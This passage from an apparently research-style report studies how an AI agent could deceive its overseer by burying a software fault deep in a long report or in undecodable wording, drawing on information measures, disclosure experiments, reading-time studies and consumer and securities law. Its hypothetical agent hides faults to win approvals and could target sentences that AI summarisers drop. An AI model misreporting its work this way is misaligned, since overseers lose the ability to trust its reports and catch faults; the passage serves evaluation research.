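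*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a message adds for someone who already has other information. This suits a technical report with a separate glossary, where the manager may learn nothing about the fault from either document alone but everything from reading them together.

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a different measure for readers with limited computing power. It counts the patterns such a reader could learn and excludes material that looks random to them, such as a file of access keys. But it isn't tied to any particular question. The manager could learn many patterns from a 300-page report and still learn nothing about the fault, so usable information fits her case better.

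### What the first page is worth

This calculation assumes that both formats state whether there is a fault, so a sound release gets an explicit "no fault". The manager's initial uncertainty is 0.722 bits. If she reads only the first page, and the first page of the long report looks the same for sound and faulty releases, no predictor available to her can do better than the base rate of 20%, so she gets 0 bits from the long report. The note fits on one page, so she gets all 0.722 bits from it.

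The last section's figures, 0.64 bits for the note and 0.02 for the long report, measured the impression of a manager who notices only some faults. Here the message is the text itself, and the class *V* includes the manager's limits. An evaluator can then vary the text and the reader separately, which helps distinguish a disclosure that wasn't read from one that the reader couldn't decode. The table compares an engineer who reads only page 1 with a manager who reads everything but understands only plain words. It assumes that the technical sentence for a sound release is as obscure to her as the one for a faulty release.

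| Where and how the report states the result | Engineer who reads page 1 | Manager who reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Page 212, technical terms | 0 | 0 |
| Page 212, plain words | 0 | 0.722 |
| Page 1, technical terms | 0.722 | 0 |
| Page 1, plain words | 0.722 | 0.722 |

### Estimating the quantity with trained models

Nobody can list every predictor a person might use, so researchers train models to stand in for the class. One model learns to predict the answer from the message, and a second learns to predict it without the message. The estimate is the difference between their average penalties on new examples. For software releases, the second model would learn to predict 20% for every release.

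In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used this method on product listings from Etsy, an online marketplace. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision than earlier ones; the largest possible increase was 0.355 bits.

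They also asked people to choose products from the same listings and to estimate how well another person who saw the listing could predict their choice. By this measure, the newer listings contained 0.015 bits less information, with a 95% range from −0.044 to 0.014. The text had become more useful for predicting a machine's choices but not a person's. The human figure depends on people's own estimates of how predictable they are, which may be poor.

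Sampling error is another difficulty. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on it with two parts, one for the complexity of the class and one for the number of examples, *N*:

2*B* × √(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*)

*B* is the largest possible penalty, and the limit holds with probability 1 − 2δ. If every predictor always gives the truth at least a 1% chance, *B* is about 6.6 bits. With 10,000 releases and 95% confidence, this part alone is 0.36 bits, half the manager's initial uncertainty. Typical errors should be smaller than this worst case, but few companies have 10,000 releases to check.

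Training the model can also lead us to overestimate what a reader can learn from a report. A model trained on thousands of the agent's reports, each labelled "sound" or "faulty", may learn that the result is always on page 212, or that the words "rollback routine" go with faults. It would then extract nearly all the information from a report that a manager without that training couldn't use. Usable information is what the best predictor in the class could get from a message, and an actual reader may get much less.

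### When the model is a poor stand-in

A model is a very poor stand-in for a human reader of the texts produced in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told language models to compress documents for another model and to disregard human readers. The results mixed several languages with abbreviations, symbols and emoji. In a test with ten long texts and three questions on each, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate on the compressed versions, while university students did worse than with the originals. An agent that disclosed a fault in this form would score well with an evaluator who used Gemini as the reader.

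Using several models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important with 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers shared about 4 of their picks, while two leading models shared nearly 9. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Agreement among five models that a sentence is prominent is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among five people. However, highlights are only a rough guide to what people notice, and these readers agreed so little with one another that no single stand-in could match them all.

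Models also have too much knowledge to stand in directly for human readers. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) had 30 students answer questions before and after reading about scientific findings, then tried to reproduce their answers with a language model. When the model simply answered the questions, it was far too accurate and never answered "I do not know". Telling it to play different kinds of student hardly helped. The researchers then had it write a short note of what a reader might remember, answer from that note alone, choose "I do not know" where appropriate and give probabilities for its answers. These changes brought its overall mix of right, wrong and "don't know" answers close to the students'. But in a later study, its estimates for individual topics correlated only weakly with what people learned. An evaluator could use such a simulation to screen many reports, but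 not to decide whether one report had informed its reader.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic stand-in for a human reader either. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites several studies in which larger models predicted text better but predicted human reading times worse.

Limiting what the model may use seems to work better. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied the messages that AI agents send after completing a task. Its simulated reader had access only to what the person who requested the work had seen. It listed the questions that person would need answered to understand the reply, and had to quote a passage that answered each one. A reply failed if a question had no such passage, if the reply didn't answer the request, or if it was in the wrong language.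 The simulated reader agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 replies, about as well as individual annotators agreed with the rest. It still missed some problems, since the annotators failed 26% of the replies in which it found no unanswered question.

### Making outputs legible to people

By this test, 54% of 480 replies from eight current models were unusable. The rate was 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82% for Claude Opus 5. Unusable replies usually referred to something the requester had never seen, or used a name the agent had invented while working. One cited "R07", the agent's index number for a research paper. Replies that followed long stretches of work failed most often. Jiang and colleagues trace many of the invented names to the agents' own notes, so an agent can write a report that its reader cannot decode without having any motive to hide something.

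Telling the agents that the reader hadn't seen their work made almost no difference. Telling them what to include, such as a direct answer and a definition of every unfamiliar name, cut the failure rate from 52% to 43% on a subset of the replies. Having a second model rewrite the replies cut it to 36%. Among human annotators who didn't know which version they were reading, on average 32% failed a rewritten reply, compared with 52% for an original. The rewrites also contained fewer errors and omissions, so the agents hadn't been giving up clarity to gain accuracy.

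Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested processed text on a larger scale, randomly assigning 4,563 people to read original passages, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The researchers kept the passages short because participants in a pilot study had searched long ones for the answer. The results therefore apply much more to a report that people can't decode than to one they don't read. The simplified passages can't have carried more Shannon information than the originals, apart from anything the model added from its own knowledge, but people could use more of it.

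Training can make the problem worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

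The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and also had it produce wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, for the verifier to learn from. As training went on, people judged the honest solutions faster and more accurately, although the researchers had not trained the model on human judgements. A verifier with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked well, but one of equal size led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. Training a sender against an equally capable reader does little to reward writing that less capable readers can follow.

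The clearer solutions were correct 60% of the time, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. The rewriting model had to preserve only the answer, so its version could be a clear argument that the first model never used.

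### From a measure to a definition

Usable information is a measure of a message, not a definition of deception. It can't be negative, so it can't show that a message left someone worse off than silence would have. An agent that writes "no fault" about every release provides 0 bits, the same as an agent that writes nothing. An agent that always writes the opposite of the truth provides the full 0.722 bits if the class includes a reader who knows to reverse it.

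A definition needs a baseline and a false or missing belief, and possibly an intention. The simplest one that supplies these is a construction of this reference and doesn't come from Xu and colleagues. A way of reporting deceives a recipient about a fact in a particular case if:

1. The sender could have reported in another way that gives recipients of her kind more than twice as much usable information about the fact.
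2. She acts as if the fact were otherwise, and would have acted differently had she known it.
3. (For a stricter version) The sender would have used the clearer way if her decision had been certain whatever it sent.

The class *V* should contain only readers who either take words in their ordinary sense or ignore them. Otherwise, a consistent liar would count as less deceptive because a reader could recover the truth by reversing the liar's statements.

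For the manager who reads only first pages, the long report provides 0 bits and the note provides 0.722. She approves every faulty release that comes with a long report, so the first two conditions hold for each of those releases. They also hold for the undecodable report, if the agent could have used plain words. With the original noticing rates, the long report provides 0.02 bits and the note 0.64, and the long report deceives her about the 19% of releases where she misses a fault. Sound releases don't count, because she has no false belief about them. The note isn't deceptive compared with a telephone call, which would provide 0.70 bits. The original agent also meets the third condition, but an agent that was only following a template, or had picked up obscure names from its own notes, doesn't.

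The factor of two is arbitrary, but a ratio works better than a fixed number of bits. If only 2% of releases were faulty, the manager's total uncertainty would be 0.14 bits, so no way of hiding a fault could reach a threshold of, say, 0.2 bits.

However, usable information is an average across reports, so an agent could keep it high by writing clear notes for most releases and still bury the few faults that mattered most to it. An evaluator could close this gap with the single-message version that Frey and Ethayarajh use, which compares the probability a reader gives to the truth with and without the message. On a faulty release, a note that the manager understands gives her log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, and a report that leaves her at 0.2 gives her none. The figure can also be negative. When the overconfident manager who thinks she notices 80% of faults misses one, the probability she gives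 to a fault drops to 0.048, a loss of 2.07 bits.

Under the first condition, as under Sobel's definition, a sender who has nothing clearer to offer doesn't count as deceptive. A developer who publishes a model's raw weights doesn't deceive anyone about what the model has learned if nobody can yet explain it. Once the developer can easily get a reliable explanation from a second model, publishing the weights alone could count as deceptive, because a clearer report is available.

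Better tools for the recipient have the opposite effect. Suppose the manager has an AI assistant that can search 300 pages and explain technical terms. If the class *V* includes a manager who uses it, both formats provide 0.722 bits and the long report no longer counts as deceptive, even if the actual manager approves the faulty release without ever opening the assistant.

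## Experiments with people given complete but complicated information

The manager's 5% chance of noticing a buried fault is invented, and so is the assumption that she knows how much she misses. An evaluator needs data on both to apply a listener-relative definition to real people. Economists have studied how people handle true but complicated reports when money is at stake, and other researchers have timed how long people spend on contracts they are supposed to read.

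### One number or twenty

In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin describe a laboratory game in which senders couldn't lie or leave anything out, but could make the truth hard to work out. In each round, the computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer produced that many whole numbers, which added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could show the recipient "3", or a table of twenty positive and negative numbers whose sum was 3. The recipient had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Recipients earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and everyone knew this.

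The 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, played 30 rounds each. The computer assigned roles at random in every round and showed participants the true number, the report length and the guess after each one.

In theory, receivers' scepticism should make long reports as pointless as silence, and every sender with a number above 1 should show it plainly. In practice, senders used five or fewer numbers only 43% of the time and at least fifteen 38% of the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% used at least fifteen, and when it was 9 or 10, more than 72% used five or fewer.

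| Numbers in the report | Times chosen | Average secret number | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,259 | 7.50 | 7.47 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 190 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 263 | 5.54 | 5.39 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 190 | 4.38 | 4.46 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1,103 | 3.46 | 4.11 | 1.28 |

Having to add up five numbers did not make recipients' guesses worse. With twenty numbers, they guessed about 0.66 too high on average. Nearly 10% of them ran out of time, and the computer then guessed at random for them, but those who answered in time still guessed 0.48 too high.

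Senders could therefore earn more by making their reports complicated. Those with a 2 could expect 71% more, measured from the lowest possible payoff, than if recipients had worked out every number. Experience helped recipients only partly, as their average error on reports of fifteen or more numbers fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Meanwhile, senders with a 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 numbers to 16.0.

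The definitions differ on these reports in the same way as on the buried fault. If recipients believe a plainly stated number, a twenty-number report on a 1 is deceptive under Sobel's definition, because the sender could have shown the 1 itself. But under a before-and-after measure, the report would be helpful. With no report, the best guess is 5 or 6, which is at least 4 too high, whereas recipients of long reports about a 1 were wrong by only 1.4 on average.

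### Sceptical answers, trusting guesses

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what the average secret number had been when a report contained 16 to 20 numbers. Only 12.6% overestimated it, which was the study's measure of naivety about why senders complicate reports. The average answer was 2.5, and the true average was 3.6. But when participants received such reports during the game, their guesses averaged 4.2. Most of them knew that long reports tended to hide low numbers, but they didn't allow for it enough when judging a particular report. An evaluator who only asked managers whether they distrusted long reports could greatly overestimate how well protected they are.

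Overconfidence may explain the gap. A recipient whose hurried sum comes to 7 should consider that long reports rarely add up to 7 and that she may have made a mistake. If she trusts her arithmetic, she guesses 7. Jin and colleagues had 160 participants add up four sets of twenty numbers for money, with no sender involved, and 34% overestimated how many they had got right. Some would do so even without a general bias, because a person who gets all four wrong can err only by overestimating. But 42% thought they had a perfect score, while 34% actually had one.

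Jin and colleagues compared the explanations by modelling a recipient who makes errors at the rate seen in the arithmetic test. The table shows how far guesses on long reports were above or below the truth.

| | Low secret numbers | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model: recipient knows senders' habits and her own error rate | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
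| Model with 12.6% naive recipients | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Model with both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

Even the recipient with no illusions overestimates low numbers by 0.71, almost as much as real people did. Nobody can guess below 1, so any error about a 1 must be an overestimate. This recipient resembles the manager who knows how much she misses and still approves most faulty releases. Overconfidence explains the rest of the pattern much better than naivety does. However, the experiment didn't vary people's confidence, so the evidence that overconfidence caused the errors is indirect. Participants also weren't paid for accurate answers about their own scores or about senders' habits.

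Knowing how likely each number is may not be enough to stop people from overestimating. Jin and colleagues gave 70 participants more sums to work out, in which each answer was as likely as it had been when reports in the game were long. They told participants these probabilities, but not that they came from the game. When the answer was 1, participants overestimated it by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. When it was 2, they overestimated it by 0.82, compared with 1.27. The sample was too small to establish whether the information helped.

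When senders reported a 1 using five or fewer numbers, recipients' guesses were still wrong by 0.6 on average. Arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain this. Some recipients may have misunderstood the game, but others may have knowingly guessed too high to reward the sender for being straightforward. This matters for the acceptance test because inferring people's beliefs from their choices would give the wrong answer for the second group, so it is worth also asking recipients what they believe.

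### Silence is easier to learn about

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the same researchers, Jin, Luca and Martin, ran a similar game in which senders could disclose their information or say nothing. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected recipients to respond, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many recipients were not sceptical enough when senders said nothing.

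When players received feedback after every round, they moved towards the full disclosure that theory predicts. The same kind of feedback did not have this effect with complicated reports, plausibly because recipients can learn to treat silence as a bad sign, but after a long report they also have their own reading of it, which they may trust too much. Once recipients have learned to distrust silence, a sender could therefore do better by burying the facts in a disclosure.

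Outside the laboratory, a complicated report is weak evidence of a bad motive. In the game, adding numbers had no use except to obscure the answer. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, find that the complexity of companies' reports does not simply rise as their performance gets worse. They argue that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure information and sometimes to give investors more of it.

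### Direct measurements of reading

Participants in these games had the report on screen and money at stake, but outside a laboratory people often don't open the document. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

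Bakos and colleagues' 2009 working paper, an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, explains how they measured this. Volunteers had installed software that logged every page they visited during January 2007, and anyone who spent more than a second on a licence page counted as a reader, which probably overstates reading. But the working paper left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so it measured how many people went looking for a licence, not how many read one placed in front of them. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of smaller companies and of free software, so a noticing rate can depend on how suspicious the reader is as well as on the document.

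In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) asked 500 Americans aged 50 or over to sign up for an invented social network, supposedly to evaluate it before its launch. About 78% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which were 4,741 words long and would have taken 16 to 27 minutes to read. The median time spent was 32 seconds, enough to read about 160 words at 300 words a minute. One clause required users to give up a kidney within six months. 83% agreed to the terms, and only four people mentioned the clause when asked to describe any concerns.

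The true noticing rate may be higher than 0.8%, because a participant could have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, or not bothered to write about it. The reading times suggest that the rate was still low. People's own accounts are less reliable than the timings. In another part of the survey, participants claimed to spend around 12 or 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks.

Two less formal sources report similar results. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that about 2,500 people installing software spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. According to *Does anyone read privacy notices?*, by the law firm Linklaters, visitors spent just over a minute on a Bank of England privacy notice that takes more than four minutes to read. Linklaters also found that easier wording made no significant difference to how many people opened such notices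 or how long they spent on them. Plain wording may help a manager understand page 212, but it won't necessarily get her to open the report.

A manager whose job is to review releases would presumably read more than someone installing a program, but she also has far more to read. At 500 words a page, page 212 comes after about 105,000 words, or six to ten hours of reading at normal speeds.

### Long AI-written reports and simulated readers

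Very little research from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often people notice one important fact in a long report or a long piece of code written by an AI. The closest studies are Guidroz and colleagues' on simplified passages and Jiang and colleagues' on agents' replies, which give some evidence about whether attentive people understand short texts. Neither these studies nor those of contracts and sums measure how often people would notice a fact on page 212.

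Language models can't yet replace human readers in these experiments. Soós and colleagues' study of simulated students and Nakayashiki and Watanabe's comparison of highlights both found that models are imperfect substitutes for human readers. Neither study tested whether a model overlooks the same buried facts as a person.

An evaluator would need to check a simulated reader fact by fact, using reports for which human noticing rates are available, because a simulation can match the average rate and still be wrong about individual facts. Suppose 90% of people notice a price change on page 1 and 10% notice a fault on page 212. A simulated reader that notices each of them half the time has the right average, 50%, but notices the buried fault five times as often as people do. Jin and colleagues' game would make a good first test. A model that added up the twenty numbers would make no errors,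 so an evaluator relying on it would wrongly conclude that the long reports were harmless.

### Measuring what managers notice

The probability of noticing a fault has three parts:

P(notice) = P(open the report) × P(reach the sentence, if opened) × P(understand it, if reached)

A rate of 5% could come from 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or from every manager opening the report and understanding page 212 while only one in twenty gets that far. The remedies would be different, so an experiment should measure the parts separately. For the release example, it could work like this:

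1. Write versions of the same report that differ in length (30 or 300 pages), in the position of the fault (page 1 or about 70% of the way through) and in wording (plain or technical). Add the one-page note, and write matching versions for sound releases.
2. Assign versions to managers at random. Tell them the true rate of faults, and give them their usual deadlines and something to gain from a good decision.
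3. Log which pages they open and for how long.
4. Ask each manager to approve or hold the release, then to give her probability of a fault, *p*. Pay her 1 − (*t* − *p*)², where *t* is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if not. She expects to earn most by stating her real belief.
5. Ask for the reasons for her decision. Only then show her the sentence about the fault and ask what it means.
6. Ask how many of twenty similar faults she would expect to notice.

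The fifth step distinguishes managers who never saw the sentence from those who couldn't understand it. The last step measures overconfidence, which determines whether belief misalignment detects a buried fault.

The sound releases serve as a control because managers sometimes hold a release for unrelated reasons. If they hold 10% of sound releases and 14.5% of faulty ones, the estimated noticing rate is (0.145 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 5%.

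To estimate noticing rates for reports that nobody has tested, an evaluator could fit a standard statistical model to the managers who opened theirs:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × log(length) + *b*₂ × position + *b*₃ × difficulty + *r*

Here *q* is the probability of noticing the fault and *r* is the individual reader's tendency to notice things. The model assumes that a change in format multiplies everyone's odds of noticing the fault by the same amount, which needs checking against the data. For example, if moving the fault forward raised one group's probability of noticing it from 5% to 20%, that group's odds would be multiplied by 4.75, and the same move would raise a group at 50% to about 83%.

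Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a noticing rate of 5% from one of 20%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. The usual formula gives the number of readers for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

Only about four of those 73 would notice the fault in the worse version, and correcting for such small counts raises the number needed to about 90. All of them must read a faulty release. If 20% of releases are faulty, the evaluator needs about 450 reviews of each version, for instance from 90 managers reviewing five releases each. Planting more faults would reduce the number of reviews needed, but managers who expect more faults have more reason to read carefully, so the results might not apply to their normal work.

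A much smaller study could show whether the agent gains from burying faults. If managers noticed 20% of faults in the long report instead of 5%, their average payoff would rise from 0.23 to 0.32, but the agent would still earn more with the long report (0.86) than with the note (0.81). The note becomes the better choice for the agent only when managers notice more than 45% of faults in the long report. If one reader in a sample of 20 noticed the fault, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%, well below 45%. The larger study is worth running if the evaluator wants to know how much harm the report does, or whether moving the sentence helps.

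### Average readers and individual readers

In Jin and colleagues' game, the median guess was correct for every secret number, but the average guess was wrong because some recipients made large errors. An evaluator who used the median recipient as the recipient model would conclude that complicated reports misled nobody.

The same issue affects the manager's 5%. Every manager may notice one fault in twenty, or one manager in twenty may read everything while the others never reach page 212. To find out which, the evaluator could give the same 90 managers a second faulty report. Probably none of them will notice both faults if they are all equally likely to notice a fault, but four or five will if only a few careful managers notice any.

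An agent that knew its readers could exploit this difference. It earns 0.70 from the long report and 0.81 from the note when the manager finds every fault, but 0.90 from the long report when the manager never finds them. It would therefore write clearly to careful readers and bury faults in its reports to everyone else.

If the agent can't tell careful readers from careless ones, the careful ones may protect the rest. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, which Bakos and colleagues set out to test. In the release example, the agent would switch to the note only if more than 45% of managers were careful. In a well-known illustration by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, it takes a third of buyers to discipline sellers. Bakos and colleagues found that 0.1% or 0.2% of software shoppers opened a licence, and estimated that a seller would do better to lose all of those shoppers than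 to add a single costly term in buyers' favour, such as maintenance and support.

How carefully people read can also depend on other readers. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied a game that rewards players for matching other people's choices. Players who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it, especially when they thought others wouldn't understand it. If a committee approves releases, testing its members one at a time could therefore overestimate how carefully they read.

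### Readers who use an AI to summarise

A manager with an AI assistant may read a summary instead of the report. Her chance of noticing the fault then depends on whether she uses the assistant, whether the summary includes the fault and whether she notices it there. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of managers use an assistant, 80% of summaries mention the fault in words they understand, and managers notice it in the summary 95% of the time. The others read the report as before and notice 5% of faults. The overall rate is

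0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.476

This is just above 45%, so the agent would now do better to send the note. The assistants would have removed its incentive to bury faults, even though more than half the faults in the long report would still have gone unnoticed.

A summary that omits the fault may leave a manager worse informed than an unread report would. If she believes that summaries mention 95% of faults, reading one that mentions none lowers her probability of a fault from 0.2 to about 0.012. Belief misalignment would count this as harm, although the unread report scored zero. The evaluator would then have to test both formats with more than one assistant to find out whether the agent's report or the assistant's summary was responsible.

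The evaluator should also record how many managers use an assistant, and run the test with the assistants they use. An agent rewarded for approvals could learn which kinds of sentences a popular assistant tends to leave out, and mention the fault in one of those. A noticing rate measured with one assistant may therefore be out of date once managers switch to another or the agent adapts.

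## Consumer and securities law: whose inattention counts

Suppose an evaluator finds that actual managers notice 5% of the faults on page 212. The agent might have expected them to notice half, and a reasonable manager, one who did her job properly, might notice nearly all. A listener-relative definition has to specify which of these recipients it means.

Lawmakers and courts have had to make this choice for advertisers, traders and companies that write to their shareholders. Their rules don't cover reports to one's own manager, so they apply to the release example only by analogy.

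### How much a reasonable consumer reads

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It explained its approach in a 1983 letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

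Before 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could find a practice deceptive if it had a "capacity to deceive". The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes an appeals court's view that the law protected "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Two commissioners dissented from the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, and critics objected that it would make deception harder to prove.

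However, the FTC accepts in its statement that reasonable consumers often don't read a whole advertisement, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because they may only glance at the headline. In a 1962 case against Giant Food, the FTC agreed with its examiner that a fine-print disclaimer was inadequate because very few readers, if any, would take the trouble to read it. Under this approach, measured reading rates are good evidence of what a reasonable person does.

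The importance of a fact matters as well as its position. In a case against Litton Industries, the FTC rejected a fine-print admission that a survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised, but accepted fine print for a qualification "of only limited relevance". It also matters whether the reader can act without reading the disclosure. In another case, the text of a contest advertisement cured a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text. A company could similarly get managers to read page 212 by requiring them to copy its contents onto the approval form.

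The long report has no false headline. But the FTC says that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so failing to disclose that it is unfit is deceptive. If submitting a release for approval similarly implies that the release is fit, the sentence on page 212 has to correct that impression, and 95% of managers miss that sentence. The FTC requires only that a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers be misled, without giving a percentage. 95% would surely be enough if the managers who stopped reading early were acting reasonably.

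Counting a misled minority is useful for judging complicated reports like those in Jin and colleagues' number game, which misled some recipients but not the median one. Those reports would pass a rule based on the typical recipient but might fail the FTC's rule.

If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This standard could count against the manager who reads the sentence about the rollback routine without understanding it, because the agent could say that the disclosure was clear to its audience if people who review software would normally understand it.

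The FTC's test doesn't require intent, although intent can be evidence. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. Materiality is close to Sobel's concept of damage, but it depends on whether the recipient would choose differently, not on whether she would be better off. The FTC's later *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* restates the 1983 test and requires sellers to disclose any necessary qualification prominently and unambiguously.

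### Hidden or unintelligible information

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers traders' dealings with consumers. Article 7 prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Article 7(2) also counts hiding such information, or providing it in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner", as a misleading omission.

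This wording fits a buried fact better than most of the formal definitions. It covers both a sentence the reader never reads ("hides") and one the reader can't decode ("unintelligible"). In a causal game, the equivalent rule would forbid drawing an observation edge just because the fact appears somewhere in the text.

A trader can provide information unclearly without meaning to, so by analogy the rule could cover an agent that was only following a company template. Courts must take account of the limits of the medium, which might excuse a trader who had room for only a few words, but an agent with 300 pages could have put the fault on the first page.

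The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under its preamble, this is not a statistical test, so a court uses its own judgement and doesn't have to follow a survey of reading rates. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice kept this description but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a consumer's decisions. Schebesta and Purnhagen (2020), in *Island or Ocean*, found that the directive was the only EU law using the term "average consumer" to have produced significant case law. The court still quoted the same text of Article 7(2) in a 2025 case published by BAILII, a free database of judgments.

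The answer for the long report therefore depends on whether a court thinks an observant, circumspect manager would read to page 212. If she would, the 95% who don't may have no complaint.

Article 5(3) provides a partial remedy. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the court must assess the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Busy managers don't obviously qualify, but someone writing a definition of deception could keep the structure and replace the listed vulnerabilities with foreseeable reading habits. The recipient would then be the average member of a group of managers whom the agent could expect to stop reading at page 40.

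### Buried facts in shareholder documents

Rule 10b-5, a US securities regulation, prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with share sales. It also prohibits omitting material facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it significant, a standard the U.S. Supreme Court adopted for this rule in *Basic v Levinson*.

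Under the "buried facts" doctrine, printing a material fact somewhere in a disclosure may not be enough. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a disclosure is inadequate if its presentation conceals or obscures the information, for example by hiding a fact in a voluminous document or scattering it in pieces. The court took part of this test from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986), which requires "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable shareholder would fail to connect the facts and realise their overall importance.

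The doctrine succeeded in *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co.* (1977), decided by the federal district court in Delaware. A railroad's charter limited the votes of anyone with more than 50 shares, until a court struck down the limit and gave every share one vote. Three months later, the railroad's directors invited its shareholders to exchange their shares for shares in another company the directors ran, where the limit would apply again.

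The prospectus said near the front that the new shares would have voting provisions similar to those "presently applicable" to the old ones, which was false. Shareholders could learn the truth only from a note to the accounts on the next-to-last page. The judge held that information buried this way did not meet the legal standard of clarity. A later letter described the voting rights correctly but didn't cure the problem, because it never told shareholders to disregard the earlier statement. The judge also imposed a heavier duty of disclosure because the same people ran both companies, which left nobody to argue the other side. The manager is in a similar position to those shareholders if the agent is her only source of information.

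The doctrine failed in *Kas*, where two directors of a bank holding company, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, also worked for the investors buying it. The document sent to shareholders before the vote disclosed most of these connections on pages 14 to 16, but some of the men's positions in the investors' companies appeared only in the annexes. The D.C. Circuit saw no realistic danger that a reader who missed the annexes would underestimate the investors' influence, because the main text had already made the close ties clear. The details in the annexes would have added little to what readers knew, whereas the sentence on page 212 would change the manager's decision.

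The shareholders also complained that the information about the two men was split between pages. The directors were listed alphabetically, and the court pointed out that grouping these two would have separated the others and made it harder to see that at least half the board had ties to the investors. The software fault and the licence problem present a similar conflict, because only one of them can go at the top of the page.

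The Third Circuit reached both results on a single document in *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1972). A mining company's 200-page statement on a proposed merger prominently reported that the company's financial advisers approved. Only Appendix Q revealed that the advisers had relied on management's data and made no independent survey. Nothing beside the endorsement directed readers to the appendix, and the court treated this as a material omission. But it accepted the disclosure of the directors' conflicts of interest, although some details were in Appendix O, because a bold heading and a cross-reference pointed readers to them.

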